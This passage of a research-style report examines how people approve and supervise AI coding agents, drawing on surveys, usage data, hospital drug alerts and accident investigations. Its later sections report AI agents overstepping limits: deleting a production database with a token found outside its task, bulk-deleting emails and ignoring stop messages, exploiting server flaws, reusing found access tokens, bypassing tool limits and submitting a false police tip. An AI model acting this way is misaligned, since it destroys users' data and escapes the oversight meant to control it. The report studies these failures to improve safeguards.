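Refusals are ambiguous too, because a user may refuse a command either because it is dangerous or because they prefer another way of doing the job. *Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools let people distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach, which would also make the logs easier to interpret.

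### How carefully people read requests

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work publicly. The sessions contain about 110 tool calls each on average. If an agent asks before 15.8% of its calls, as Kiro did, it makes about 18 requests per session, as many as in Yan's simulated day. If one in 1,000 requests is harmful, someone who runs five such sessions a day would see a harmful request about once every 11 working days.

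Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If these answers are accurate, a user could approve nearly every request without reading it and still think about deletions.

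The 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* seem to have been less selective. 64% of them often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, and at least 21% often did so for each type, including destructive commands. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly more careful with its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some type without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

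Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how many requests they approve. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. Warning developers about accidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, approved destructive commands without close review less often.

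Some users also reduce the number of approval requests they get. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. Others turn off the restrictions entirely. Approval fatigue can therefore remove a gate as well as weaken it, and neither necessarily lowers the approval rate.

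A company can measure how often people catch harmful requests by planting some, and Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request partway through a session, according to the company's description, which the software developer Willison quotes on his blog. Hyrax, a software vendor's blog, reports that 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

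This is much worse than the 60% in Yan's experiment, and somewhat worse than the 21% that the research on rare targets suggested. In the cost example, a catch rate of 17% would raise the loss at which a gate pays for itself from about $1,400 to about $31,000. At 13.6%, the approver would catch slightly less than the 15% assumed for a watcher, so the gate would never be worth its cost. That conclusion depends on the assumed 15%, and watchers might also do worse in a test like this one.

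The testers may have cared less than people who own the files at risk. The decline within a session may mean that requests wear people down, but careless people may also be overrepresented late in a session, because testers who click without reading get through 50 requests sooner. Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and the makers of the coding tool Cursor all published their findings on approval while promoting automatic reviewers, which gave them a reason to present manual approval as weak. For example, Gomes and McPeak state in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but give no measurements of this for Cursor.

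Claude Code users are more willing to reject a plan than a single step. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. A plan describes a whole task in ordinary language, so it may be easier to judge than a shell command. Many of these rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but they suggest that users consider a plan more carefully than they consider its steps one by one. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that agents took fewer problematic actions when users oversaw them through plans.

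### From approval to supervision

Some users let the agent run and step in when necessary, which replaces the approval gate with supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) traces this shift in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, under which Claude works without any manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. Those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The paper also reports interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%.

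Anthropic sees this as a sensible change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let routine work run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's internal data fit this interpretation. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

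The same numbers could also reflect a gradual loss of control. Someone who has turned off approvals can no longer refuse an action in advance, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. The study reports separate averages for auto-approval and interruption among people with the same experience, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who have turned off approvals. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction under any form of oversight.

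Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work right. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping Claude from doing something dangerous was not among the five most common reasons, although the first could include such cases. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they intervene when an agent misunderstands the task, but only 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

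People also tend to object after an agent has acted rather than interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns but objected to the result after 45.7%. Correcting unreleased code afterwards is usually good enough, but a later correction can't undo an irreversible action.

Anthropic also reports that Claude limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions, and that it does so more often than people interrupt it. But in the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Their data come from early adopters who share their logs, and neither source represents all users. Still, the conflicting findings are a good reason not to rely on the agent to ask before it does something irreversible.

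The survey evidence suggests growing trust in agents more than a deliberate change in method. If developers had handed over more work as a strategy, those who gave agents more autonomy might be expected to add other protections. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that these developers approved actions without close review more often and used safeguards no more than others did. Of all the developers surveyed, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, though a survey cannot show how well they watch. Only 20% said they log or audit the agent's actions.

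### How often an action is irreversible

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. The estimate is based on 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from the traffic of companies and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, not on the Claude Code sessions. The researchers had Claude judge each call from its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far. It judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

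The 0.8% figure could be too high or too low. A tool call does not usually show whether a backup exists or who may restore it, and some of the riskiest calls appeared to be tests with no real consequences.

If the 0.8% figure is accurate, a session with 110 tool calls would include nearly one irreversible action on average, so a busy user would encounter them often. Coding sessions may well differ from Anthropic's wider sample. One approval request per session would be much less tiring than 18, but it is difficult to pick out the right action.

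In the same study, 87% of calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Users abandon such approvals when they can, which supports the claim about friction. But the study did not measure how much harm occurred under approval and under supervision, so it cannot support a claim about safety. It also does not show whether a rule covering only the irreversible 0.8% would work.

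### Reports of damaged files

Reports of failures show what oversight has missed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without approvals. Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated harm. Most came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers labelled the first 100 by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

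User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not show what the command would do (a few cases involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In one Codex example, an instruction to replace one word in a file became a long shell script, and the prompt also offered to stop asking about that type of edit.

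The two problems need different remedies. People who have turned off approvals might accept them again if there were fewer. People who get uninformative requests, like Olson and Sarter's pilots, need to see what the action will change.

The reports cannot show that auto-approval is especially dangerous. The 80 cases make up 28% of the total, which is within the 20% to 40% of Claude Code sessions that run with full auto-approval. The comparison is crude, because the reports cover 13 agents and include weaknesses that harmed nobody. To find out whether auto-approval raises the risk, researchers would need to know how many sessions of each kind ended without damage.

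Public reports also include the gate's failures but hardly any of its successful refusals, because people rarely report a mistake they caught in time. Company approval logs record both but do not distinguish them, so a refusal that saved a folder looks the same as thousands of other refusals.

The reports are better evidence of how serious the harm can be. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the harm, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 23% with total loss and 17% with partial loss. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair. The 40% is far above the 0.8% of actions that Anthropic judged irreversible, which is expected because people mostly report serious damage. In 83% of the cases with enough information, users noticed the harm immediately, but by then the agent had already changed, deleted or leaked the files.

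### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have much longer experience with software that requires confirmation. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact dangerously with another one the patient takes, the prescribing software shows an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. This is a pre-execution check like those for agents, except that a person chooses the action and the software flags the risk.

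Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites rates of up to 90% and attributes them to poor visual design, inconsistent drug databases and alerts with little clinical relevance. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* gives rates above 90% for medication alerts in general, and warns that doctors can get into the habit of overriding alerts and miss important ones.

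These rates are similar to those for coding agents, but they come from a different mix of requests. Claude Code used to ask for approval of ordinary commands, whereas a drug alert appears only when a rule flags a possible problem. If the rules were reliable, a 90% override rate would be much more worrying than a 93% approval rate. But many of the rules are too sensitive, and doctors are often right to override the alerts.

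Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts from 2020 at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them. In 33% of the overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27.1%, that they would adjust the dose as recommended. Overrides for other stated reasons made up only about 37% of all alerts. But some doctors may have picked a reason just to close the window, and the override records do not show whether anyone monitored the patient.

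Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Only ten looked at patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. A count of favourable studies does not show how large the benefit was, and successful projects may be more likely to be published. But a 90% override rate does not mean that the alerts do nothing, because the other 10% may include most of the dangerous orders.

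### A stop that doctors could hardly override

One response to people clicking through warnings is to make the warnings harder to dismiss. Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2010, with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take warfarin. About half of the clinicians worked under the usual practice. The others got a warning that essentially prevented them from prescribing the two drugs together, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from a US government patient-safety service.

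The trial counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. Penn Medicine, the university health system involved, reports a success rate of 57.2% with the near-hard stop and 13.5% without it, based on 342 alerts. This is strong evidence that a gate's design can change what people do, since the clinicians were treating real patients and were randomly assigned to one version or the other.

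After about six months, the university's review board ended the trial early. Four patients in the group with the stop had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, though none came to harm. If about half of the alerts were in that group, the stop changed roughly 20 orders for every delayed treatment.

The delays also expose a problem with the trial's measure of success. The trial may have counted it as a success when a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed, because the clinician did not reorder it within ten minutes. The rate at which people refuse agents' requests has the same weakness as a measure. A company could raise the number of refused deletions by making approval more awkward, without knowing whether people were refusing the right ones.

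The trial was also too small to show how much bleeding the stop prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 of the changed orders would have led to a serious bleed. With about 75 changed orders, the stop would have prevented one or two bleeds, too few to distinguish from chance. The review board therefore had to weigh four known delays against a benefit that nobody could measure.

Researchers and the board discovered the delays because they were following the patients. In ordinary use, a refused request usually leaves only a line in a log, and the person who needed the action may not know it was refused. A company that makes a gate hard to override should therefore provide a quick route for urgent cases and check what happened to abandoned requests.

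## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators, unlike companies that study their approval logs, start from a known harm and work backwards, so they can often establish what the system did, what people could see and how long they had to respond. They study few events, but those events had real consequences, and the people involved were not taking part in a test.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

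During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is an air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky and, depending on its mode, either recommends firing or fires by itself. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

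The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the first loss, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

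This was an unsafe approval as much as a failure of supervision, because people decided to fire. They had a minute, which is long compared with most takeover times measured in drivers, but almost all their information came from the software that had misclassified the Tornado. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have given them new information, as in Arrow and Fisher's land problem, but it could have killed them if the missile had been real. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered general threats more than false alarms.

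The system had more control in the second case. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby when a false missile track appeared. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they were needed. This removed the last obstacle to automatic firing, and the system launched before the people in charge had decided whether to fire.

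*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, gives the figures that best explain both losses. Two of the Patriot batteries' eleven engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Over the same weeks, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. The panel estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to cause a death eventually.

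The designers had built a largely automatic system for heavy missile attacks, in which most threatening tracks would be hostile. In Iraq, there were many friendly aircraft and few missiles. Firing by default is right in a heavy attack but can be wrong in conditions like Iraq's, as in the invented missile-defence example. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. The Tornado case suggests that involvement alone would achieve little, since a crew with no independent evidence will usually confirm what the screen shows.

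### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The job of the safety operator behind the wheel was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an interior camera, and published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

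| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The software changes its classification several times and fails to predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back braking for one second |
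| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked less than a second after the impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second pause before hard braking because the software raised false alarms, and they did not want the car to brake hard unnecessarily. During the pause, the software was supposed to verify the danger or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the operator until the pause ended.

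The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator's job was to watch the road. At 45 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 59 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in about three seconds at that speed. An operator who relied only on the alert could not have prevented the crash. The shortest average takeover time in the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined was 0.69 seconds, more than three times as long as the warning this operator got.

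The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because of a personal phone, which had been streaming a television show. The operator had looked down for about a third of the drive. The agency also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and doing too little about complacency. Managers could have watched recordings of operators at work, but rarely did. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

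Volvo, which built the car, had also fitted it with automatic emergency braking. This might have worked better than either person, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with the feature on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the results deserve some caution, but even much worse results would have been better than the actual crash.

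Uber stopped testing on public roads, then resumed in December 2018 with two operators per car, live monitoring of their attention, and Volvo's braking system switched on. Uber also removed the one-second pause. Adding the second operator may be the least valuable change, because the crews Skitka and colleagues tested missed as many events as people working alone.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

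Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The speed of the harm can't fully explain what happened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling its case against the firm.

Knight's router broke large customer orders into small ones and sent them to the market. Before 1 August, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had not used since 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The function had once counted filled orders and stopped sending small ones when the large order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter. When trading opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending small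 orders and did not stop when the large ones were filled.

In about 45 minutes, the router responded to 212 customer orders with more than four million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with several billion dollars in unwanted positions. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so stopping the router after ten minutes instead of 45 might have prevented most of it.

People were monitoring the trading, but their tools were poor. The main monitoring screen produced no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits on each account, so whoever looked at it had to know them already. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the router. Starting at 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and described the old function as disabled. Knight had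 not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The first attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there as well. People who notice a problem in time can therefore still choose the wrong intervention. Turning off the whole router would have been safer than repairing it, but Knight had no procedure for doing so for this kind of failure.

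A single share purchase is easy to offset by selling the shares again, but Knight's four million trades were much harder to offset because selling the positions quickly moved the price against the company. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades in only six of the stocks. Knight soon merged with a competitor. It also paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, in the SEC's first case under its rule on automatic pre-trade controls. Such controls might have stopped the orders without anyone watching.

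### Three people approve Citibank's payment

On 11 August 2020, three people approved a Citibank payment that none of them intended. Citibank managed a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon and was supposed to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders that day. It also sent them the entire principal out of its own money, for a total of about $900 million. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan described the process in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), after a trial at which the people involved testified.

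The bank's loan software could not easily pay interest to some lenders without also treating the loan as repaid. Staff therefore entered a full repayment and tried to redirect the principal to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank. This required them to fill in three fields, but they filled in only the one named "principal" because they believed it was enough.

Citibank's rules required three people to handle such a payment. One contractor in India entered it, a second checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three misunderstood the fields in the same way, so the two reviews added no protection. The rule set the number of people, but catching the error required someone who knew the software better or who looked at different evidence, such as the total about to leave the bank.

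The software warned that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The intended interest payment would also have left the bank, and the warning gave no amount, so it did not show whether $7.8 million or $900 million was about to be sent. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study were most likely to miss conflicts of this kind, in which the automation does more than the person expects.

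Time pressure seems to have played little part, since the staff would have approved the payment even if they had spent another ten minutes on it.

Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. In February 2021, Furman ruled that they could keep it. Under New York law, a creditor who is mistakenly paid money it is owed may sometimes keep it if it did not know about the mistake. In September 2022, the federal appeals court overturned the ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management*. It held that this rule did not apply, because the loan was not due until 2023 and the size and timing of the payment should have led the lenders to ask questions.

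For two years, nobody knew whether Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders could be reversed. The lenders could have sent the $500 million back in moments, but Citibank could not make them do it. Revlon, the borrower, went bankrupt in the meantime, which would have made it hard to collect the money from Revlon instead. Many loan contracts now require lenders to return mistaken payments, which makes future errors easier to undo without changing how bank staff approve payments.

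### The PocketOS deletion

No one had to approve the deletion of PocketOS's database, which Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* dates to a Friday afternoon in April 2026. The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume.

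To do this, the agent needed a token, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account, and that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the narrower options obvious. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but no software enforced this. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it after the event in answer to a question that assumed guilt. It does show that a rule in an agent's instructions can have no effect on what the agent does.

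Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the call that deleted the data had taken only nine seconds, so recovery was the only option left. The most recent backup that PocketOS could use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at car rental companies that use PocketOS's software, and staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

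Abdelwahab reports that the customer later got back all its data. Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of events such as fires and hardware failures, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane had believed the backups were gone, but the deletion had only made them appear unavailable. Many later accounts describe the data as permanently lost, repeating what Crane believed at the time.

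But PocketOS could not have done the recovery itself or relied on it in advance. Eleven days earlier, the customer in *Postgress volume lost* had asked for a snapshot from Railway's own infrastructure, without success. Another customer, who had deleted a database's contents with a command inside the database, asked for the same help PocketOS had received. A reply in that thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, called these "two very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume through its own systems. The three customers did similar damage to their data but had different prospects of recovering it.

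The recovery also did not make up for the lost Saturday. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to API deletions and now delays deletion of the backups too.

Crane proposes a different safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Crane's suggestions include typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. Typing the name would probably not qualify, because an agent can do that. A text message to the owner's phone would qualify if the agent has no access to the phone.

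### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on the social network X how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had emptied much of her inbox. The agent ran on a small computer in her home and took instructions through a chat app. Yue had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she agreed. It had followed similar instructions for weeks on a small test inbox.

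Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when a task exceeds the limit, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary. Yue believes her instruction was lost in this step. The agent then began removing emails in bulk without asking.

She saw this on her phone and typed several messages telling the agent to stop, but it continued. She finally ran to the computer and stopped the program there. By then, the agent had archived or moved hundreds of emails to the trash. Archived emails still exist, and mail services usually keep trashed ones for some weeks, so she could probably have recovered most of them. If the agent had been sending emails instead, stopping the program would not have undone those already sent.

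Yue's arrangement looked like an approval gate for weeks, but the agent could always act without her approval. On the 1978 scale, she thought it was working at level 5, when it could move to level 7 at any moment. Successful tests could not reveal this, because as long as the agent waited for approval, it behaved just as it would have if it had been unable to act without it.

Her stop messages had the same weakness because they were more text for the model to process. Closing the program worked regardless of what the model did. Crane reports a similar case from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A stop control on a phone is therefore useful only if it shuts down the software or cuts off its access.

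Afterwards, Yue's agent wrote a rule into its own memory file that it must show its plan and get approval before acting in bulk. This makes the instruction less likely to disappear, but the agent could still fail to follow it. To turn the rule into an approval gate, Yue would have to let the agent read and label emails but make deleting them require a step that only she can complete.

### A false police tip that nobody noticed

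Yue at least saw the emails disappear. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that nobody saw until people or software reviewed the records. It groups them into four categories:

- exploiting software flaws to run commands on somebody else's server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- reaching data that a token or a fee was supposed to protect
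- using link-shortening services to get round limits in a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects in the real world.

The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. It submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, without a name or contact details.

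The instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to submit forms. Whoever wrote them presumably thought "destructive" covered the dangerous cases, so the model had to judge whether a tip to the police was destructive. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a separate case in which a model was instructed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway. The first case called for a broader rule, and the second called for software that enforces the rule.

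Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Police learned of it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), although a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never passed on to investigators. A spam filter on the receiving end, in which Anthropic had no part, had prevented the harm. If a detective had spent August looking for the witness, a correction in October could not have recovered that time.

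The way such tests are run helps explain the delay. Park's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times to measure average performance and catch rare behaviour. No person could watch all these runs or approve every action in them. Anthropic had kept full records, and from July its staff searched them, first for security tests that should have had no internet access and later for tests deliberately given access. Such records allow problems to be found later, but they do not replace a person who can intervene.

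Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's tool for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in a program on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. The PocketOS agent had similarly searched for a token when it met an obstacle. An approval gate on one route gives little protection against an agent that tries another route when refused.

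Anthropic had already improved its containment and monitoring that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes these changes, which followed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The false tip predates the improvements, but nobody found it for another four weeks. In October, the company switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some tests offline and changed its training.

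Bot Mutiny reports that new tools blocked all the described cases when Anthropic tried them. Blocking these cases is a minimum requirement, since the developers knew which ones the tools had to block. Switching off internet access is stronger protection because it also covers behaviour nobody has anticipated, but it makes tests of web research less realistic.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What acted, and how fast | Who watched or approved | Time to prevent it | What people could undo | What changed afterwards |
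|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Software misclassified an aircraft; the crew fired | The battery crew approved | About a minute | Nothing; two deaths | The inquiry led to recommendations on firing rules and training |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | The system fired once its launchers were ready | The crew supervised | Almost none after the order to make ready | Nothing; one death | An advisory panel recommended more operator control |
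| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | A car at about 40 miles per hour | One operator supervised | About 5.6 seconds from detection, 0.2 from the alert | Nothing; one death | Two operators, attention monitoring, emergency braking switched on |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A router made four million trades in 45 minutes | Staff supervised without useful alerts | 45 minutes, plus 89 minutes of unread emails | Trades in six stocks | A penalty and an outside review of controls |
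| Citibank, 2020 | Loan software sent about $900 million | Three people approved | No pressing limit before approval | Part within days; the rest depended on a two-year court case | Loan contracts that require lenders to return mistaken payments |
| PocketOS, 2026 | An agent deleted a volume in nine seconds | Nobody approved | Practically none | All the data, with the provider's help; not the lost working time | A 48-hour delay on deletions |
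| Yue's inbox, 2026 | An agent removed hundreds of emails | Yue supervised, and thought that she had to approve | Long enough to save part of the inbox | Probably most of the emails | A written rule in the agent's memory |
| False police tip, 2026 | An agent submitted one form | Nobody | None before submission | A correction, before anyone acted on the tip | No live internet in Anthropic's internal tests |

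The people supervising failed for different reasons. The Uber operator was not looking, Knight's staff did not understand what they saw, and Yue had no working stop control within reach. More attention would have helped only in the first case. In the two cases where people approved the action, they had too little independent information, though Citibank's staff had plenty of time.

In all three cases with AI agents, software never required a person's approval, so none of them shows a working approval gate failing. They support enforcing a gate outside the model, but they provide little evidence about how well people would have judged the requests. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence of how well people judge requests, and its results are not encouraging.

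### Missing successes, hindsight and several causes

Investigations begin after something has gone badly wrong. If watchers face 100 dangerous situations and stop 95, investigators will examine the other five, and every published case will show a watcher who failed. If watchers stop only five, investigators will have 95 cases to choose from, but the published ones will look much the same. A collection of accidents therefore cannot show what share of harmful actions a watcher or an approver stops.

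The Patriot inquiries come closest to supplying the missing comparison, because the Defense Science Board counted sorties and successful engagements, but nobody recorded how often a crew saw a false missile track and rightly held fire. Aviation partly fills this gap with confidential reports of near misses, such as those NASA has collected since the 1970s. Operators of AI agents could do the same. Anthropic has partly done this by searching its own records, where it found actions that had hurt nobody and that no outsider would have reported.

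Selection also affects which failures become known. Crane and Yue have large audiences and gave vivid accounts. An agent that slightly corrupts a spreadsheet every week may cause more damage in total without appearing in the news.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decisions that led to it. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each outcome had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%, even though Fischhoff had asked them to rely only on the other facts.

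Professional reviewers have the same problem. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had been injured, varying whether the injury was temporary or permanent but keeping the treatment the same. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points.

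Knight's 97 emails therefore look like a clearer warning now than they did at 8:01 that morning. Judging whether staff should have acted requires knowing how many similar emails they received on days when nothing went wrong. If they received thousands, a rule to investigate every one would have caused the same fatigue as frequent approval requests. The same applies to Citibank's warning message, which staff must have seen before many correct payments. The Tempe operator's case is different because the whole job was to watch the road, so looking away was a mistake whether or not a crash followed.

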